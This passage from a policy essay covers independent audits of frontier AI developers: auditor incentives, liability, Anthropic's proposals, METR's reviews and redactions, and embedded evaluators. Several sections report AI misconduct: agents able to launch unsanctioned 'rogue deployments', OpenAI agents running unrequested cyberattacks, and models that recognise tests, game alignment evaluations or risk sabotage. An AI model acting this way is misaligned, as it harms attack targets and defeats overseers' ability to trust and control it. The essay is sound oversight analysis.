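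Having developers pay into a common fund achieves little if each still picks its own auditor, because an auditor that loses a developer still loses the fee. In their study of factory audits, Short and colleagues also found hints that the power to choose the auditor may matter more than who pays. A common fund is useful mainly because it makes it practical to assign auditors to developers. The fund can pay a fixed fee that covers a thorough audit, as in Gujarat, so a developer can't bargain the fee down or withhold it from an auditor it didn't want.

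The pool could be fairly small compared with the industry. A 0.1% levy on a developer's revenue of $10 billion would raise $10 million a year. The pool's manager would need to be independent of the developers, because an industry body could withhold work from strict auditors. Brundage and colleagues list several options, including a levy, a fund run by a regulator, and payments from business customers in high-stakes industries, but they don't recommend one because there is so little evidence. In January 2026 they called for progress towards alternatives by the end of the year. Under the December accord at the White House, the companies still hire their own auditors.

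### Checking the auditors' work

Back-checks raise the chance of exposure. The 28% in the table assumes that an overseer repeats a random fifth of all audits and always finds what the first auditor concealed. It also includes the original 10% chance that someone else exposes the problem. If the overseer found only a third of concealed problems, the total chance would be 16%, concealment would cost $4.8 million, and the auditor would still slightly prefer to conceal.

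To make repeat audits more effective, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures, evidence and reasoning in enough detail for someone else to follow. They also suggest that auditors register their tests and criteria for success before seeing the results. The overseer would then know to ask about any registered test missing from the report. A repeat audit can't help much if both auditors share a blind spot or want to please the same developer.

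An auditor also needs a reason to do thorough work. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to model a market in which private regulators choose whether to invest in good methods, and AI companies see that choice before deciding how safely to behave. If a thorough audit costs $1 million more than a superficial one, and the government pays the same fee for both, an auditor who does the superficial audit keeps the extra $1 million.

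Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can backfire. Companies behave more safely when they know their auditor is good, so a good auditor catches nobody and earns nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. A thorough auditor then gets paid for deterring bad behaviour as well as for finding it.

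This result comes from a model with 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, and real auditors may behave differently. The scheme also requires a government that can discover what auditors missed, which is another reason for back-checks. Bova and colleagues warn that very generous payments could slow companies unnecessarily when the risks are low.

Someone has to run the back-checks and punish auditors who fail them. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, which could pay more than a government does when competing with AI companies for staff. It would write standards, accredit auditors, and fine them or refer serious cases to the authorities. A government would have final approval over its standards.

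The design is also meant to protect the body that oversees auditors from capture. Several governments would share the power to appoint and remove its board members, its funding would come from varied sources, and many board members would come from outside both AI and auditing. No single government could replace nearly the whole board, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission did with the PCAOB. But the United States would have to let other countries help choose who oversees the auditors of American companies, and it may well refuse.

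### Liability and insurance

If people could sue an auditor for harm caused by its silence, the auditor would lose more when someone exposed that silence. But a small auditor can't pay out more than it owns. A government could require auditors to carry insurance, which would help victims get paid. The auditor might then lose less from a scandal, though, unless its insurer charged careless auditors more.

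Liability can also discourage honest reporting. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report might sue the auditor. A 10% chance of a lawsuit that cost the auditor $20 million would add $2 million to the expected cost of reporting a finding. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, who usually have much less money than developers, will turn down work on the riskiest systems.

They therefore suggest a "safe harbour", legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, follow established practice and handle sensitive information responsibly. They warn against making it so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. A sensible rule would protect auditors who report problems but leave them liable if they hide any. Developers could offer part of this protection now by promising in their contracts not to retaliate.

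An insurer that covers a developer has a better reason to want an accurate audit, because if the auditor underestimates the risk, the insurer charges too little and pays for the resulting harm. An insurer that chose the auditor would be more likely to dismiss it for missing a problem than for reporting one. In the calculation, this would lower the chance that an auditor is dismissed for being honest.

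But the insurer has no financial stake in losses above its policy limit. With a $500 million limit, it loses the same amount whether a disaster causes $1 billion or $50 billion of damage. Some insurers are also starting to exclude harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for ordinary risks from using AI systems, and less well for the very uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, and to require developers that sell to them to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

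Insurance also depends on developers being liable for harm and on insurers being able to predict how courts will treat that liability. Ball describes how uncertainty about liability in the United States in the 1980s made it hard for many, including makers of vaccines and aircraft, to afford or even find insurance.

### Anthropic's proposal for its own oversight

In June 2026, Anthropic combined several of these remedies in its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), a set of recommendations mainly for the US federal government. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the proposals, the company argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

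The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent assessor, which Anthropic calls an "evaluator", within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer or major conflicts of interest involving the people who carry out the review.

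The evaluator would see the unredacted versions of the developer's latest risk report and system cards, get access to its most capable models, and receive reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review of whether the risk report contained enough information, was well reasoned and had only appropriate redactions. The review would also state whether the evaluator disagreed with any key claim, especially about the overall level of risk. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what it liked, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. This would partly counter the pressure that comes from depending on the developer for access, because a developer that obstructed its evaluator might be criticized publicly for it.

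Anthropic is less definite about who should choose and pay the evaluator. To prevent "evaluator shopping", it suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated ones could be randomly assigned, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also recommends exploring a licensing system and arranging government or pooled funding, and mentions cooling-off periods as a possible extra safeguard. Unless legislators adopted these options, the developer would choose its evaluator and could probably pay it. The framework does not make clear whether a fee, or the hope of another one next year, counts as a financial interest.

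The enforcement options would give developers a reason to avoid the weakest evaluators. A government agency could find a developer in violation if its evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough, or had too little time or access. The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem. One suggested safeguard against abuse of this power is to make the agency go to court.

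Anthropic is proposing rules for audits that it would itself face. It already publishes risk reports and has let METR review one, so the required parts may be easier for it to meet than for its competitors. The parts that would most reduce its control over its auditor are optional. But some proposals clearly go against its immediate interests. It wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including its own, and says that complying with a federal scheme should not protect a developer from liability under state law.

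### Private regulators that compete

Licensed auditors could also take on more of a regulator's job. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private bodies to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these bodies, which could set detailed requirements, monitor the company and fine it. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had set out the idea with Hadfield in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Measures in California and Virginia use a related concept, the independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO is a private body that a government licenses or recognises to verify developers' compliance or safety.

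Hadfield and Clark want to solve two problems: governments lack the technical skill to write good rules for AI, and companies that write their own make choices about public risk for which voters can't hold them responsible. Competition is supposed to attract investment and talented engineers into better ways of checking AI systems. To guard against biological weapons, for example, a government could require developers to hire a licensed company to attack their models. An expert group would license only companies whose tests justified high confidence that the models would not help terrorists make certain toxins.

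Private regulators might compete on leniency, because developers could switch to one that found fewer problems. Hadfield and Clark argue that these regulators should compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because a regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes the government set would lose its licence. They add that competitors would have an incentive to expose each other's cheating.

This reply is strongest where a government can measure outcomes. For example, it can compare the number of self-driving car accidents under each private regulator to see which one is too lax. But for catastrophic risks, a lenient regulator may look the same as an efficient one for years, because the government can't count epidemics that almost happened. It would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise it was assumed to lack.

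Hadfield and Clark acknowledge many of these difficulties. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX as failures of private or delegated oversight, and they say that their scheme can't make up for a lack of political will. They also admit that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI. They argue that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies, but this advantage disappears when there are only a handful of frontier developers.

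Ball suggests a different answer to the race towards leniency. Developers could choose to join a scheme with yearly audits. Those that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body ignored violations, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer it certified would lose this protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax.

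The threat of revoking a certifying body's licence would work best against a body with few important clients. If two bodies certified all the frontier developers, revoking one body's licence could expose half the industry to lawsuits, including developers that had done nothing wrong, so the government might hesitate to do it. Each developer would also prefer a body that treated it leniently and other developers strictly.

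The legal protection would remove much of the liability that gives insurers a reason to demand accurate audits, so Ball's scheme and insurance would partly work against each other. Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to deal with misuse of such a general technology, since intelligence can contribute to almost any kind of harm. Brundage and colleagues, including Ball, think the case for protection is strongest where a developer could not plausibly have prevented a user's deliberate misuse. They warn that giving developers broad legal protection in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

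### Government auditors

A government auditor doesn't need the developer's fees, and the developer can't dismiss it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes, mostly in the United States, to look at when governments do this work themselves. The regimes cover aircraft, radio devices, online platforms, company accounts, financial securities, medical software, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

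Public bodies tended to be more involved where the risks were severe or uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, the information was sensitive, and a few companies dominated the industry. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies judge the evidence themselves. For radio devices, private testers do most of the work, because there are too many devices for a government to test each one and a faulty one does relatively little harm.

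Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If the risks are serious or poorly understood, or the audit involves sensitive information, the company should not choose the auditor.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could acquire them. A large number of audits favours private auditors.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers: a public body, an outside auditor appointed by one, an auditor chosen by the company, or an internal auditor.

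For frontier AI, they conclude that public bodies should take part directly in tests for critical risks that require access to a model's internal workings or other sensitive information. Private auditors under public supervision could examine governance and most security practices and run standard tests that need only a model's answers.

The comparison describes how governments have arranged audits but doesn't measure whether those audits worked. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works well if it suits the conditions in its industry. Some of their measures are rough. For example, they measure public concern by the number of Google News results. Aviation is one of their examples of high public involvement, yet the FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees contributed to a disaster. Their argument for public auditors is plausible mainly because public auditing removes the auditor's dependence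 on the developer, and the nine cases add only modest support.

A public auditor has other interests, too. A government may want its country's developers to stay ahead of foreign rivals, or may buy their products. It may also refuse to tell the public what it is doing, as the United States did in 2026.

A June 2 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would submit certain models to the government up to 30 days before release. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the draft with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft on August 4 but had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains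 hidden* that the framework was still secret on September 10.

The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on September 1. The group complained that the government had not disclosed what the framework contained, which companies were taking part or what legal authority it relied on (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the White House's cyber office then declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The office withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including a seven-page framework dated July 31 (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026).

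Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to pass published test questions, and details of dangerous capabilities could help attackers. These reasons don't obviously apply to the names of the participating companies or the legal basis for the scheme. The companies under review had seen a draft of the rules that the public couldn't read. In Bovens's terms, the government was receiving an account from developers but giving hardly any to the people it was supposed to protect.

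Other governments have been more open. Brundage and colleagues single out the UK's AI Security Institute for publishing a relatively large, though still limited, amount about its methods and findings. People can also use freedom of information law against a government agency, and they may learn something even if they lose. The lawsuit produced a list of the withheld records, which nobody could demand in the same way from a private auditor. A law creating a public auditor could go further and require it to publish its criteria, a list of the models it has tested and a summary of each conclusion.

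### Too few auditors

Most of these remedies depend on having enough qualified auditors. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety assessment. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo about 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

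Suppose four organisations are able to audit a developer's biological safeguards. A rotation rule excludes the one that did the last audit, and a cooling-off rule excludes another because its lead researcher recently left the developer. A third is busy with a different developer. Random assignment can then only pick the fourth, and the developer can guess this in advance. If the fourth performs badly, the regulator may be unable to take away its licence because no other auditor is available.

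Back-checks also need qualified people, although an overseer can save effort by repeating only part of an audit. A government audit office would compete for the same staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. They based the estimate on an American industry worth $25 billion in 2024, so it may now be too low. If the government hired most of these people from existing assessors, the private sector would lose many of its auditors.

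Brundage and colleagues want to train academics as auditors, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income. Large accounting and consulting firms could also work with small specialist groups, and one lead auditor would be responsible for the whole report. This would bring in people who know how to audit, but a large firm may have other business with the developer to protect.

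Hadfield, Clark and Ball all expect AI to do more of the work of oversight. This could help small teams read records, run tests and repeat each other's audits. But if the best tools come from the companies being audited, auditors will need a way to check those tools and a guarantee that a developer can't withdraw them after a bad report.

Until there are more auditors, regulators will have to decide where the strictest rules matter most. One option is to assign auditors at random in high-stakes cases, as Anthropic suggests. A developer could still choose its own auditor for routine checks of its procedures, while a regulator would assign the auditor for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Brundage and colleagues warn against requiring more audits than the available auditors can do well, because some auditors would meet the demand by doing poor audits.

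## What outside assessors can see and publish

Random assignment and a guaranteed fee would make it safer for an auditor to be honest, but even an honest auditor can report only what it has seen and is allowed by contract to publish. A developer might show it a finished risk report but no internal records, so it would miss whatever the report leaves out. Or the auditor might get full access to one model's biological safeguards while the greater danger comes from a different model that only the company's staff use. It might also discover the truth but have to remove the evidence from its report before publication.

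All of these limits affected outside assessments of frontier developers in 2025 and 2026. METR describes the terms of its assessments in detail, including their weaknesses, so its reports provide much of the evidence on how the limits work in practice.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far a conclusion depends on trusting the company.

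| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best existing practice; recommended as a starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information and relies less on the company's statements | How large the risks are across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
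| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers the full range of systems, processes and risks | More about the whole company, but without ruling out deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | As for AAL-3, with the fewest assumptions | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

A higher level requires more access. Brundage and colleagues list the inner workings of models, training processes, how computing power is allocated, governance records and staff interviews. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that no outsider may read, but the auditor would need a reason to trust the summary, especially if the developer's own model wrote it.

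An AAL-1 audit could catch honest mistakes and weak reasoning, but it wasn't designed to detect deliberate deception, so a company that set out to deceive the auditor might well succeed.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a more limited role for outsiders. It says assessors can confirm a developer's own work, test a model by different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Supplying staff is closer to consulting than to auditing. To confirm existing work, an assessor might rerun the developer's tests, review their design, or examine the argument from the results to a claim of safety.

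The Forum acknowledges weaknesses in these methods. To rerun a test, an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, and both are often hard to get. A review of the argument relies on documents that describe how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they actually work. The Forum also describes developers as deciding when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look. A developer could therefore avoid outside scrutiny of how its staff use unreleased models by not requesting it.

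### Following a framework and having a good one

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines reviews in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. According to the paper, such reviews would probably improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but they cost money and could damage the company's reputation or create new ways for secrets to leak. For each practical question, such as what the reviewer may read and how much to publish, the paper offers minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options.

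A compliance reviewer has written criteria to work from, but the developer under review wrote them. A developer whose framework required only one easy test before each release could pass the review every year. To judge whether the framework is adequate, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what evidence would show that a model's risk is below that level.

A company can judge the risk from its models correctly and still misjudge whether they have crossed its own thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic was right about the danger but wrong about the threshold. A dangerous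 model that stayed within every threshold would be worse, because a reviewer checking only compliance would have nothing to report.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The Trust has some independence from the managers whose work the review would have covered.

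Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks much of the talk about verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that developers don't make structured claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests only because it learned to game them during training. She wants the evidence itself to be public because she doesn't think safety standards can develop from judgements that nobody else can inspect.

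When an audit is confidential, readers who trust the auditor may learn whether today's model is safe, but other researchers can't learn what a good audit looks like or where that one went wrong. This is a serious objection to confidential auditing. Because some evidence has to stay private, the objection mostly counts against redacting more than necessary.

### What METR found with better access

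METR's access to Anthropic has grown. In 2025, it did a pilot review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model would secretly work against its developer (METR, 2025). METR read an unredacted copy of the report and a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, received written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

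In early 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about the report, according to METR (2026). METR found the evidence generally clear but the reasoning weak in several places. In the March version of its review, METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment, meaning how likely it was to detect a problem.

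METR also assessed Anthropic's redactions in that report, including whether the company's public reasons for them were good. Ordinary readers can't do this because they see only a gap in the text. A company will find it harder to hide something embarrassing by calling it sensitive if an outsider has read the missing passage and can comment on it.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found the evidence inadequate and noted that Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a negative one. METR published this original review together with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what was wrong with the first version of the report. They might never have learned this if METR had commented privately and then reviewed only the improved report.

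The August risk report is the clearest example of what private access can add. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative wording.

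Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false. But it gave readers a firm upper limit that the company was unsure of. Someone who read only the public report would have had no reason to object to the sentence.

### What METR could not publish

For some earlier evaluations, METR had to submit its reports to the developer for review and approval. METR's Lucas Sato said that its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none of these redactions affected the conclusions, but readers can't verify this.

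The four companies in METR's pilot study of early 2026 had no right to approve the final report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. The report included the unwelcome finding that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made such deployments highly robust.

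METR said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information. METR wrote each company a private report before asking for that approval, so a company could have read a damning assessment and withdrawn without the public ever knowing it had taken part. The companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

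METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships affected what it wrote. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. An auditor should leave out claims it can't defend, whoever the client is. The other concessions are more worrying, because customers and regulators would learn a lot from knowing which company was worst.

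Anthropic had even more control over a review that METR published in October. It could veto publication or redact any part of the text, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions. But METR called the review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so Anthropic had little need to censor it.

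METR had much better access for its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it lost much more of its evidence to redaction. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

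METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though a true figure close to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. Part of the evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models in the analysis reduced this figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

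The acceleration became clear only when METR added Anthropic's internal models to the publicly released ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at the released models could argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change in pace.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

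Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, because if the study is right that AI development is accelerating, publishing the methods responsible could make the acceleration worse. But the same information is commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have wanted to keep it secret even if publishing it were safe. Outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction.

Redactions matter more when the hidden evidence is hard to interpret, because readers then have to trust the assessor's judgment and not just its ability to copy a number correctly. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert might therefore have read it differently. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, although one of the report's central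 conclusions was that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the study and accepts the redactions as a condition of getting it, but he wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. A legislature or regulator with access to the unredacted version could question both METR and Anthropic about it, which the public can't do.

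### How assessors are paid

METR takes no money from developers. Its donors include the UK government's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

Apollo Research and SecureBio, by contrast, charge at least some of the developers they assess. Neither arrangement determines who controls publication. In the November study, METR took no money from Anthropic and still had to remove most of its best evidence, while an assessor that charged a fee could have a contract that let it publish everything. Readers of an assessment need to know both how the assessor was paid and what it was allowed to publish.

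### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

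A promise to slow down is hard to check, because a company can train a stronger model without telling anyone. Amodei therefore proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors.

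Dario Amodei conceded that Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, could not replace outside assessment, admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

The arrangement with METR began in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said evaluators should be experts and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

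Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, details the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

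The table compares these terms with those of METR's earlier work in 2026.

| Assessment | Access | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four developers, February to March | Most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI | No veto over the report, but a company could withdraw silently or redact private information about itself |
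| Review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Study of AI research at Anthropic, November | Internal data, the private risk report and about fifteen interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, from October | Laptops, offices, internal tools and staff | No veto; redactions only in predefined categories, on which METR can comment |

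As written, the new terms are the best of the four for the public. The heavy redactions in the November study don't show how the new arrangement will work, because METR did most of that study before Anthropic announced the terms, and Anthropic's right to redact was broader then. But a few narrow categories of redaction could still cover a lot of important evidence. Anthropic gives information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material, and both are central to assessing how fast its models are improving.

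### Objections to embedding

Maurice Chiodo, a University of Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". His comments appear in Krywko's Scientific American article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo thinks an auditor given a million documents can do no more than an auditor given none, because auditors mainly need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since nobody can audit a role they don't understand. A team of six can't cover every role at a frontier developer, though it might cover the roles involved in one narrow subject.

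Embedding gives auditors the access to people that Chiodo asks for, but it also makes them familiar with the staff, which worries him. He describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, join the staff for Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Boeing's authorised representatives, who worked for the company while acting for its regulator, are a reason to take this risk seriously, although METR's researchers, unlike them, are not employees of the company they assess, Anthropic.

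In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to the independence standard for accountants. He also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has.

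METR's record only partly supports this objection. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic publicly, and in November, after Gyges wrote, it said that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold that Anthropic thought they had not reached. But METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about overall risk in its 2025 pilot review and in its May and November 2026 reviews of the sections on automated research. Anthropic may simply have been right each time. The harder test will come when METR believes that a model Anthropic wants to release is too dangerous.

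Gyges's point about authority is stronger. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. A bank can't remove its supervisor, who reports to an agency with legal powers. Anthropic invited METR in and could end the arrangement, though it would have to explain this publicly because it had promised access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that legislation should cover embedded evaluators as well as testing and auditing. If a law guaranteed their access, the comparison with banks would be much closer.

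Chiodo and Edwards also object to Anthropic's control over redactions. Chiodo says a company that reserves that control in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial rather than technical.

Amodei replies that Anthropic may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. This rule protects an assessor's conclusions better than the evidence for them. If METR found that a safeguard failed because of a flaw in how Anthropic trained a model, Anthropic could not redact the failure, but it might be able to redact the explanation as confidential information about the model's design. Readers would then know that the safeguard had failed but could not judge whether Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

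METR's right to publicly call a redaction unjustified helps deter such redactions, because a complaint would embarrass Anthropic. The right would work better if METR didn't depend on Anthropic's goodwill. In the earlier pilot, that dependence made METR reluctant to object to redactions. If an independent referee could read the disputed passages and decide whether to publish them, METR wouldn't have to challenge Anthropic publicly. The referee could be a judge or a regulator with experts who hold the necessary clearances, as long as neither METR nor Anthropic could choose or dismiss the referee.

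Rotating some of the embedded researchers, or having METR staff who never work at Anthropic review their drafts, could reduce the familiarity problem. Both would occupy more of METR's small staff, and rotation would lose some of the company knowledge that is the main advantage of embedding.

### Models that recognise a test

An auditor with full access and complete freedom to publish still faces a problem that financial auditors don't have. A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

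In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that when the user seemed to work for an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. These differences could affect embedded evaluators in particular, because a model they reach through a company's internal tools may respond to them as if they were the company's staff.

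Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person they were talking to. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models. So an auditor who finds no mention of a test in a model's reasoning can't conclude that the model didn't suspect one.

Running more tests doesn't solve this. Suppose a model attempts no sabotage in 1,000 realistic scenarios. If it behaves the same way in real use, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it would attempt sabotage in fewer than 0.3% of similar situations. But if it recognises the scenarios as tests, the auditor learns almost nothing about how it behaves when it detects no oversight, and another 10,000 such results would add very little.

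Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Embedded evaluators can do this better than visitors with a test account, since they may be able to examine records of the model's ordinary work inside the company. Steinhardt is not convinced that sampling is enough, because it doesn't let evaluators anticipate new problems. If a model would misbehave only in a rare and important situation, the sample might not include any misbehaviour.

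Auditors can still say how a model behaved, under which conditions, and whether they saw any sign that it had recognised the test. They cannot yet certify how it will behave when it believes nobody is watching. This limit would apply even to an AAL-4 audit, because ruling out deception by the company does not necessarily rule out deception by the model.

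## What laws and pledges now require of auditors

METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, but an Illinois law enacted in July 2026 will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. Six companies have also promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Under both the law and the pledge, the company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor doesn't need a licence.

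The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for outside evaluators. The table compares the three sets of rules.

| | Illinois law | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
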